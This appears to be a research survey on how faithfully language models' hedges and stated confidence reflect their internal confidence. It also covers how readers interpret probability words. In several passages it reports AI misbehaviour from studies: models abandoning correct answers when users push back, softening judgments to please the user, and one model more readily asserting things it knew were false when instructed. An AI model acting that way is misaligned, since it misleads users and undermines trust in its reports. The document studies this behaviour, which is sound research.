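In a smaller experiment with three models, the researchers put a few words of praise, criticism or nonsense before the question. The praise included "You are a genius", and one nonsense line was about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Added text | Average rating (0 to 10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
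| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |

All three additions raised the ratings, even the criticism, which would make a person less sure if it had any effect. The increases were under half a point, but the correlation fell by a third to a half. Telling the models to make their ratings reflect their own probabilities had no significant effect. The experiment tested only remarks placed before a single question, so the effects could differ in a conversation of many turns.

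### Hedges that nobody asked for

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hedges a model produces unprompted, which are the ones ordinary users see, mark errors. Five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions. The instructions asked only for accurate and concise answers. Each question had a complete version and one without the detail that identifies its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

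Two researchers read the answers and sorted them into three levels. "I think" and "might" counted as hedged, and "definitely" as assertive. The middle level, "qualified", covered both words such as "likely" and "generally" and every plain statement, so an answer this study counts as unhedged may contain a weak hedge.

With both versions of the questions pooled, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and the others 40.2%. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of answers:

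| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |

Hedged answers were over 50% more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, but hedges were rare. A reader who double-checked only the 200 hedged answers would catch 128 errors and miss 390.

This is also why the AUROC was only 0.56. In about 70% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, either both answers have a hedge or neither does, and these ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

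The generous middle level probably isn't the main reason for the low score. Tao's team used a continuous scale, which gives "likely" some weight, and got the same average AUROC on SimpleQA with a plain prompt. Asking models to hedge raised the AUROC, so unprompted hedging may understate what they can do. The request for concise answers in Sadi's experiment may also have discouraged hedging.

Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while the older Gemma 3 27B hedged 19% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 18%. The coding of hedges was less reliable than it appears from the final figures. The two raters at first agreed only moderately about which answers were hedged. They then reread the definitions, scored the answers again and agreed on every one.

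Some of the errors may have been honest mistakes in Yona's sense, meaning wrong answers that a model gives consistently and with high internal confidence. About a quarter of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The researchers had no access to the models' probabilities and didn't carry out their plan to repeat questions, so they can't tell how many of the 390 errors a faithful model would have hedged.

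### Guesses forced by a missing detail

The incomplete questions avoid part of this problem. A model that names a tribe without knowing which chief the question is about is guessing, even if it knows about Geronimo. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer in about a third of cases. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions.

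Among wrong answers, hedges were only slightly more common on incomplete questions (27.3%) than on complete ones (22.3%), and the difference could be chance. But comparing only wrong answers slightly understates how well the models hedged, because a correct guess should be hedged too. Among right answers, hedging doubled from 8.2% on complete questions to 16.4% on incomplete ones. Overall, the models hedged about 22% of their answers to incomplete questions and 14% of their answers to complete ones. The missing detail did affect their wording, but most answers to incomplete questions still had no hedge.

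As with ambiguous questions, the most useful reply would include the assumption behind the answer, not just a hedge. A reply such as "If you mean Geronimo, the Apache" would immediately show the user that the question left out the name. Only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) named an assumed subject or mentioned the missing context. Some shortened questions still contained enough information to suggest the answer, so not every unhedged answer was a blind guess.

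### Doubt inside the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces often contain words such as "wait" and "maybe", so they might record doubts that the answer leaves out. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) split traces into steps at each blank line. They used a second model to score how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and three measures to estimate the reasoning model's internal confidence in the step.

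The sampling measure cuts off the trace just before a step and has the model continue from there ten times. Confidence in the step is the share of continuations that agree with it. This avoids comparing whole traces, which may reach the same answer through different steps.

For each token, DeepConf averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely candidates, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. Five candidates with a probability of 20% each give a score of 0.20. If one candidate has 99% and the other four share the remaining 1% equally, the score is 0.60, because the negative logarithm of a very small probability is large. A high score therefore means one candidate is much more likely than the others.

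The third measure, called Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), is based on token probabilities and on how strongly a step's internal representation is related to the previous step's. It carries doubt forward through the trace:

confidence after a step = 0.4 × confidence in the step itself + 0.6 × confidence after the previous step

If confidence stands at 0.9 and the next step scores only 0.4, it falls to 0.70. It then takes several sound steps to recover.

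Across steps, the decisiveness of the wording was only loosely correlated with all three measures, with rank correlations of 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for sampling. DeepConf's correlation may be the highest partly because its score depends on the wording itself. A phrase like "Wait, maybe" can continue in many ways, so it would lower a step's DeepConf score as well as its decisiveness, even if the model's confidence in the underlying claim hadn't changed.

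On a revised version of Yona's faithfulness score, the two main models averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the measure. These averages are not necessarily an improvement on the 0.5 to 0.7 that Yona's team reported for leading models, because the revised score covers only the range of confidence a model actually uses. If that range is 0.6 to 1, wording that always sounds 80% sure scores about 0.9.

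The wording also had little to do with how often the models were right:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-8B: correct | DeepSeek-R1-8B: decisiveness | QwQ-32B: correct | QwQ-32B: decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 64% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.54 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.75 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
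| HLE (expert questions) | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B got most legal questions right and nearly all expert questions wrong, but its reasoning sounded equally decisive on both.

Training a model to reason can make its wording more hesitant without lowering its internal confidence. The team compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had learned from another model's reasoning traces. On SuperGPQA, the trained version's wording was less decisive (0.46, compared with 0.80 for the original), but its internal confidence on the RCC measure was slightly higher (0.89, compared with 0.84). A Qwen model changed in the same way. Both models had apparently copied the hesitant style of the traces. Prompting the reasoning models to express their own confidence made almost no difference to faithfulness.

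Hedges in a trace can still help identify wrong answers. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) counted hedges in seven models' reasoning on three sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the answers had no hedges in their reasoning, and 96.1% of those answers were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. Most of the answers without hedges came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, for which the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. This pattern did not hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only seven of its 775 summaries had no hedges, and only four of those seven answers were right.

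For the remaining answers, the researchers also counted phrases that show the model checking its work, such as "let me check":

hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges ÷ (number of checking phrases + 1)

Four hedges give a ratio of 2 with one checking phrase and 0.5 with seven. The idea is that a doubt matters less if the model then resolves it. The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as a stated percentage (0.745) and semantic entropy (0.74). Combining the ratio with the stated percentage raised the AUROC to 0.79.

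These results are compatible with the low correlations that Gani and colleagues found, because a model can sound too hesitant throughout its reasoning and still hesitate most on the questions it gets wrong. Pandey and colleagues also built a separate list of hedges for each model from 90 of its traces, which allows for differences in style that a general scale of decisiveness does not account for.

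### Whether the doubt reaches the answer

Many users read only the final answer, so doubt in the reasoning trace helps them only if the model repeats it in the answer. Gani and colleagues scored the traces, not the answers, but one of their examples shows that doubt can disappear between the two. Asked whether a sentence from a court decision overruled an earlier holding, QwQ-32B wrote in its reasoning that it was "uncertain because the absence of prior case details makes it speculative". It then answered with a legal explanation that expressed no doubt and ended in "No". The answer was correct, and a single example can't show how often this happens.

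The probabilities of the answer's tokens can also fail to reflect doubt. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that in models that work with both images and text, the probability of the final answer rose during reasoning at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. Once a reasoning trace reaches a conclusion, the answer mostly repeats it, so a high probability shows that the answer follows the trace, not necessarily that it is true. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), which tested similar models, uncertainty in the trace predicted false answers better than uncertainty in the answer itself, with scores of 0.65 against 0.49 for Qwen models and 0.76 against 0.72 for GLM models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that in mathematics and logic, how uncertainty changes over a trace strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct.

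A long trace can contain serious doubts a page before the model states its answer plainly. A test of faithfulness that compares the plain statement only with the probability of the answer's tokens would miss those doubts, and would count the statement as faithful if the two matched.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models in these studies are well behind the current leaders. For newer models, developers' system cards, which report test results, give some indirect evidence. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The result also applies to Fable 5.1, which the public could use and which, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, is the same model with additional safety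 filters.

Yona and colleagues recommend that models refuse less, provided that they hedge the extra answers they are unsure of. Anthropic's comparison counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so it doesn't show whether the additional errors were hedged. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. In those cases, a confident statement reflects the instructions rather than the model's confidence.

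### What better hedges would have to fix

The view that hedges should report internal confidence is weakened by how poorly calibrated that confidence was. In Zhang's instruction-tuned models, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.286 and the stated ratings 0.287, so reporting the probabilities faithfully would not have improved calibration. In the base models, the probabilities had an ECE of about 0.13 or 0.14 and the ratings 0.19, so it would have helped. The studies of reasoning traces give this view more support, since they suggest that the model's own text contains useful information about errors and that the answer could convey more of it.

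Band's approach starts from what a reader should believe. On Sadi's questions, a well-calibrated reader would give an unhedged answer a 60% chance of being right and a hedged one 36%. Few people would take a plain statement as only 60% likely to be true. More than four in five answers had no hedge, so choosing better between "probably" and "likely" would help these readers little unless the models first hedged many more of their answers.

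The incomplete questions support Ulmer's argument that a model should explain where its doubt comes from. They also show a limitation of scoring hedges alone. Sadi's error rates and AUROC exclude replies that only asked for clarification, even though the models signalled a problem most clearly and usefully in those replies.

Sceptics can cite the AUROC of 0.56 as a good reason not to rely on unprompted hedges, but the alternatives they prefer also need care. DeepConf, RCC and sampling gave average confidences of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.88 for the same text, QwQ-32B's reasoning about the court decision. The strongest sceptical claim, that expressions of doubt are only a habit of style, is hard to reconcile with Pandey's results. Simply counting the hedges and checking phrases in one trace identified wrong answers about as well as comparing ten separate answers.

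## How prompts, stakes, users and long conversations change stated certainty

Most tests of hedging ask a model a single question in a fresh chat. Ordinary users ask follow-up questions, argue, say they are worried, or reach the model through an app whose developer has added its own instructions. Suppose a model says "I think Kenya became independent in 1963" and the user asks it to say more. If the next answer begins "It was definitely 1963", the extra certainty needs an explanation, because the user gave the model no new evidence.

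There may be a good reason for a model's stated certainty to change. Working through the details can reveal grounds for confidence or doubt, and a user who suggests a different year from the one in the model's answer has provided a little evidence. The change is harder to defend when the model has gained no relevant information.

### Five turns of neutral questions

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether models become surer of an answer just by talking about it, and pre-registered the prediction that they would. Three models each answered a question and then four follow-ups that added no information, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" For comparison, they also answered the same question in five separate chats.

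The prediction failed. These are the changes in stated confidence between the first and fifth turns, in percentage points:

| Model | All questions | Factual | Technical | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 |

Only Claude's overall change was statistically significant (p = 0.03). In the separate chats its confidence fell by just 0.4 points, so the conversation seems to have affected its confidence.

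But Harshavardhan used only 15 of the 150 prepared questions per model in the conversations, five of each type. Claude's fall on open-ended questions, from about 87% to 78%, therefore rests on five questions. On factual questions the models started close to 100%, which left almost no room for a rise. According to the paper, the confidence figures came from a follow-up that appeared only once in each conversation, and it's hard to see how that gives a figure for both the first turn and the fifth.

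The calibration results are even less believable. Across the separate chats, Gemini's ECE fell from 0.33 in the first to 0.005 in the last. The paper calls this a natural improvement that long conversations prevent, but the chats shared no memory, so the model could not have improved from one to the next. A more likely cause is that the study marked open-ended answers as right or wrong, although the questions had no single correct answer. The reported rise in GPT-5.2's ECE during conversations, from 0.36 to 0.63, deserves little weight for the same reason.

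Claude's declining confidence may have been reasonable. A person who has to expand on an opinion four times often thinks of objections to it. On Yona's view, the lower confidence figure is right if Claude's answers had also become less stable by the fifth turn, but the study didn't measure their stability.

### When the user argues back

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured what happens to calibration when the second message tries to talk the model out of its answer. Their measure, ECE@T, is the usual calibration error computed only on the answers given at turn T. A single score for the whole conversation could hide a model that starts well calibrated and gets worse. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the error in its token probabilities rose from 0.06 at the first turn to 0.26 at the second. Stated confidence was usually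 less well calibrated to begin with, and in eight of nine comparisons it also got worse:

| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (school science) | Natural Questions (web searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.47 |

These errors can grow without any rise in confidence. Suppose a model is 75% confident on average and gets 70 of 100 questions right. If a persuasive user talks it out of 20 right answers and its confidence stays at 75%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 25. Llama did abandon right answers far more often than it corrected wrong ones. Even among conversations where its confidence rose, an average of 23.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one.

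The proposed remedy, MTCal, is a small network that computes a confidence score from the model's internal activity. The team groups the answers at each turn by their token-probability confidence and trains the network to predict each group's accuracy. If second-turn answers with confidence around 0.85 are right only 55% of the time, the network learns to give them a score of about 0.55. MTCal kept the error below 0.10 at every turn.

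A companion method, ConfChat, uses that score while the model is writing. It rates each candidate for the next token as follows:

rating = λ × the token's probability + (1 − λ) × MTCal's confidence if the model continues with that token

The setting λ determines how much each part counts. From the second turn on, ConfChat also considers candidates based on the original question alone. This weakens the effect of the user's persuasion and made answers more accurate in the team's tests, but it could also make the model harder to correct when the user is right.

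Neither method teaches a model to hedge. A user would still read "It was 1964" unless the interface displayed the score or the model learned to put it into words. Both methods also need access to the model's internal activity, and MTCal needs training conversations with known answers.

### "You're wrong" and "it was 1963"

A user who objects often does two things at once, saying that the answer is wrong and naming another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two. Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation with several alternative second messages:

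| Second message | Wrong answers corrected, out of 81 | Right answers lost, out of 119 | Change in stated confidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 | −0.10 |
| Says it is wrong, names no other | 12 | 71 | −0.16 |
| Names the right answer only | 57 | 10 | −0.08 |
| Says it is wrong, names the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 |
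| Names a wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | −0.14 |
| Says it is wrong, names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 |

The model mostly followed whatever answer the user named. When the user objected without naming an answer, the model gave up 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones. It didn't weigh the user's suggestion any better when the user hedged. When the user said "I think it's" followed by the right answer, the model corrected itself on 29.5% of the 200 questions, compared with an average of 27.5% for all the everyday phrasings that named the right answer.

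Stated confidence fell after every message, even when the user agreed. It fell by 0.15 when the user objected and supplied the right answer, although accuracy rose from 60% to 85%. This pattern seems specific to one model. Microsoft's Phi-4, by contrast, became more confident after all four of the main messages Tran tried on it. The tendency to follow an answer the user named was much more general, appearing across models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

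Tran also compared stated confidence with three other signals in the same Qwen conversations. The first was the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its first answer was right. The third was a self-check, which measures the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

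| Second message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says wrong, names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Says wrong, names the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Merely asking again lowered one signal, raised two and left one almost unchanged. Tran concludes that the four can't all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. If so, the view that hedges should report internal confidence has a problem, because someone has to choose which signal counts. When the user talked the model out of a right answer, the self-check fell by about 0.85 on average, so the new answers must have scored as very probably false. Stating them plainly was badly unfaithful by that signal, but the token probabilities did not indicate that they were probably false.

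Calibration error can rise or fall after persuasion, depending on the experiment. The error in Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence on TriviaQA rose from 0.44 to 0.58 in the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues but fell from 0.50 to 0.38 in Tran's. The two studies used different ways of arguing with the model. In Tran's, the model's stated confidence was far too low, averaging 28% when 59% of its answers were right and 10% when 44% were right.

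Changing an answer because the user suggests another can be reasonable, since the user may know better. But a user who guesses 1963 and is told "Yes, it was 1963" may take this as independent confirmation, and so count their own guess twice. This would distort the reader's beliefs, which are the focus of Band's approach. Replying "You may be right, but I can't confirm it" would avoid the problem.

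### Serious conditions and anxious patients

A serious condition makes mistakes more harmful, but it doesn't make a given answer less likely to be true. Jackson and colleagues asked chatbots about risk words such as "rare". The chatbots gave fewer figures when the condition was severe or the patient sounded anxious, but the effect varied by model. ChatGPT-4o gave no figure in 93.5% of its replies overall, so that rate had little room to rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 30.9% of replies overall and 42.8% of replies to anxious questions.

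When the researchers then required a number, severity or anxious wording significantly changed it in 33 of 40 combinations of chatbot and risk word. These replies explain what a word means, so they don't show how sure a chatbot is of its own answers. But the official meaning of "rare" on a drug label doesn't depend on how the reader feels, and a patient who gets a different figure because they sound worried has been misinformed. Anxious patients also received replies that were 69% longer on average, which is easier to defend as an adaptation, provided the answer is still easy to find.

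Stakes alone had no systematic effect in the six settings that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used, which is the right result on the faithful view. Ulmer's approach allows more explanation when a mistake would be serious. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses that idea in its evaluation, where human raters judge whether hedges suit their context. One of the contexts is a "High-Stakes Professional Assistant".

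### When the evidence does change

A model should become less certain when information is missing. An experiment from August 2026 tested this with 500 multiple-choice items from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. One version of the items added wording that made the clinical situation sound uncertain. Another removed the correct option, so the model should have declined to choose.

Accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but the models' confidence didn't fall to match, and confident errors became much more common. Models differed widely in how often they declined to answer when the right option was missing, and some kept choosing wrong options with high confidence, which is plainly a fault. Adding vague wording is a less decisive test, because the question may still contain all the facts needed to answer it, and a model could be right to ignore the wording.

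A useful reply to a doctor would identify what information is missing. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives false certainty 1 point out of 5 and a generic "please consult a doctor" only 2. A reply earns 3 if it names the source of the doubt, such as the lack of a chest X-ray. For full marks, it must also separate established conclusions from probable and possible ones and, where relevant, propose a step that would reduce the uncertainty. These criteria are close to what Ulmer's team ask for. By this standard, "be more cautious in medicine" is a poor instruction if it only adds disclaimers.

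### The user's mood

Li, Menon and colleagues (*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, 2026) tested how a user's mood affects models' responses. Seven models replied to opinions people had posted on Reddit. In some runs, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) said that the user had recently been feeling sad, lonely, angry, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic.

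Mentioning a mood significantly increased the number of hedges per sentence in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and mood, and the number of boosters in 42. Hedging was heaviest when the user was sad, lonely or distressed. A score that subtracts hedges from boosters could hide these increases, because both went up. Some of the extra hedges probably express sympathy. The "might" in "You might feel a sense of satisfaction", for example, doesn't make any factual claim less certain.

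The models' judgments also changed when the team took a second set of posts, in which people described conflicts in their own lives, and presented each one either as a stranger's story or as the user's own. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this "highly unethical" when the juror was a stranger, but told the user that it "might have been beneficial" to disclose the connection. The model had shown no doubt about the stranger's conduct, so its polite hedge to the user was unfaithful.

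Even with no mood mentioned, the models dropped between 28% and 46% of their critical judgments when they addressed the person concerned. Mentioning that the user was lonely raised this share by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and mentioning joy raised it by 7.8. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose by 16 points when the user mentioned distress in conversation, but changed little when the system prompt mentioned it.

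People don't agree on how to handle such cases either. In *Empathy in Explanation* (2025), participants told patients why they were ill. The researchers classed about half of the participants as tactful, based on how they described themselves. When an insecure patient drank heavily and had a virus, these participants mentioned only the virus. The other half were more candid. Ulmer's proposal to follow human practice therefore doesn't settle how much to tell a vulnerable user, though it does allow a model to deliver a firm judgment kindly.

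### System prompts and personas

Whoever writes the prompt can largely decide how uncertain a model sounds. For its experiments, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* used prompts to produce explanations at three levels of certainty. The least certain explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure the answer is". A company could do the same in a system prompt that its users never see, and the hedges would then reflect the company's preferred style.

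There is little direct evidence on how personas affect stated certainty. One prompt in *MetaFaith* gives the model "a shy and bashful personality", but it also includes an instruction to hedge when uncertain, so any effect could come from that instruction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) found that models told to act as native speakers of a language gave more tentative personal advice than they did when writing in that language, but this comparison changes the language as well as the persona. Ulmer's experiment with employees, bosses and monarchs better isolates the effect of the role, which did change how models expressed uncertainty.

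The way a user tells a story has a measurable but tiny effect on how certain a model's wording is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* rewrote 2,939 personal dilemmas and counted boosters minus hedges in four models' explanations. Telling the story in the third person had the largest effect, raising that count by 0.082 per 100 words, or about one extra booster or one fewer hedge in 1,200 words. When narrators blamed themselves, the explanations became slightly more hedged.

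The verdicts were much less stable than the wording. Changing the point of view changed 24.3% of them, and moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%, compared with 8.3% when the researchers asked again without changing anything. The study reports no effect of the system prompt on hedging, only on verdicts. But a reader of the explanations would have had little warning that telling the same story differently could change the verdict.

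### Who the user is

Some users want to hear about uncertainty more than others do. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with science news in which readers who liked to hear about uncertainty trusted scientists more when a story disclosed it. Readers who didn't like it found a story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt. A model could reasonably give the second group a shorter explanation, but if it left out the doubt altogether, they would end up with less accurate beliefs.

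No published experiment appears to have measured whether a model hedges differently when a user claims to be an expert. The nearest evidence is on whether models change their answers. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) took questions about images that five models had answered correctly and added a user's claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer 45% of the time on average when the user appealed to authority and 58% when the user simply asserted it, so the appeal to authority did not make them more likely to change their answers.

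Researchers have tested different subject areas more, but the subjects also differ in difficulty, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the subject itself. A fair test of expertise would keep the question fixed and change only whether the user says "I'm a cardiologist" or "I'm a patient". Yona and Band would both want the model to convey the same certainty to both users, as with the doctor and the patient who asked about the same lump. If the cardiologist also proposes a diagnosis, that is evidence and may reasonably change the model's confidence.

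## How readers interpret hedges, in English and in other languages

A cardiologist and a patient may interpret the same "probably" as different probabilities. Intelligence analysts and psychologists measured such differences for decades before chatbots existed.

### What people take probability words to mean

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered 65%, and that the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

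Kent and a colleague drew up a table to prevent this. Their first draft had eleven terms, but they decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. The second had five:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
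| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

On this scale, Kent's 65% would have been "probable" and his colleague's 20% "probably not". He wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility".

The table never became compulsory. Some colleagues ignored it or laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", wanted to keep looser expressions such as "may well". He admitted that they were partly right, because many readers were poets too and would miss the precise meaning of a carefully chosen "probable". A later CIA survey by Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

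Even one person rarely has a single number in mind for a word like "probable". *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) described a word's meaning as a curve that shows how well the word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For one reader, "probable" might score 0 at 40%, 0.5 at 60% and 1 at 75%. This vagueness is separate from disagreement between people. According to the reviews summarised in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person tends to read a word consistently, but one may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Other studies dispute that consistency, because the same person can read a word differently in a new context.

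In the largest test, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked over 11,000 people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, to interpret eight sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. The vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average reading of "very unlikely" as 41%.

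Both averages are closer to 50% than the scientists intended. This may be partly because someone who misreads a phrase that means 5% can guess at most 5 points too low but can easily guess much too high. Readers' opinions about climate change may also affect how they interpret the sentences.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 924 people and sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant. The team then compared each person's range with the official one:

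overlap = points shared by the two ranges ÷ points from the lowest end to the highest

If someone reads "very unlikely" as 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw the words alone, 39% when they were offered a link to a table of definitions, and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Fewer than half of the people offered the link clicked on it.

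People also disagreed more about negative phrases than about positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was 13 points for "likely" and 21 points for "unlikely", so two readers of "unlikely" would often differ by 20 points or more. The topic may also matter. "Likely" averaged about 74% in this study but 54% in an earlier survey by Budescu's team about climate, even though the IPCC's definition of the word is the higher of the two definitions.

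Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, members of the public gave figures for the word from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less, and one thought that "triggering is likely" meant an avalanche on 8 slopes out of 100. Such a low figure may be sensible among people who regard a 10% chance of an avalanche as high, but a skier would need to know that they use the word this way.

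### Models as readers

A chatbot that summarises a medical letter or a scientific paper has to interpret the writer's hedges before it can pass them on. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that words such as "maybe" had very little influence on two early language models, one of them GPT-2, although both learned quickly with extra training.

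By 2024, the larger models interpreted hedges much as the average person did. Belem and colleagues asked 94 people, and then ten models, to interpret 14 phrases as probabilities. The phrases appeared in sentences that readers could not check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". A model's score for each answer was the percentage of people who had given the same answer. If 25% of people read "likely" as 70%, a model that answered 70% scored 25.

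A reader who always gave the most popular answer would have scored 27.6 on average. Google's Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 scored 24.4, while individual people averaged only 17.6 because they often disagreed with the majority. Seven of the ten models beat the human average. However, typical answers score higher, and the models' answers varied much less than people's. A company that used a model to predict how customers would read a phrase might therefore get the average right but miss how much customers differ.

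The models did worse on trivia statements, where their knowledge of the facts biased their readings. Their scores fell by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for people. In another test with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models showed the same bias, with gaps of 6 to 17 points between true and false statements.

In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two passages with the same structure. Scientists thought it "probable" in one that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and in the other that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. In the first headline, scientists "conclude", while in the second, a study "suggests" a "possible link". The weaker headline may be better for public health, since the claim about vaccines is false, but it misreports how sure the scientists in the passage were.

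Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) tested each phrase separately in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an earlier survey of 123 people on 17 phrases. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median matched the human one for "almost certain" and "about even", but was 10 points away for "probable" and 15 for "likely", which are among the words chatbots use most.

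The newest of these comparisons, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* from August 2026, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model assigned a probability to each of 11 terms ten times, and the researchers compared the averages with results pooled from 20 older human studies. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave most of the other terms higher probabilities than people do.

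The paper's figures for pairs of opposites show the size of this shift. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. People's ratings add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%, so the models rated the two words about 5 points higher than people did on average. The shift was between 3 and 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and just over 1 point for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The models may overrate negative words slightly more, but that difference was only 2.1 points and could be due to chance.

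"Possible" was the exception, with an average of about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading because people split into two groups, one close to 0 and the other close to 50. The same ambiguity troubled Kent, who noted that people use "possible" both for anything that isn't ruled out and for something with low odds. Readers could take a model's "it's possible" in either sense.

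The paper warns that someone told that side effects are "unlikely" may imagine a lower risk than the model uses that word to express. This would follow only if models use the word for the same probabilities when writing as when reading. To check for such consistency, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and later asked what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, a larger error than if they had answered "50" every time.

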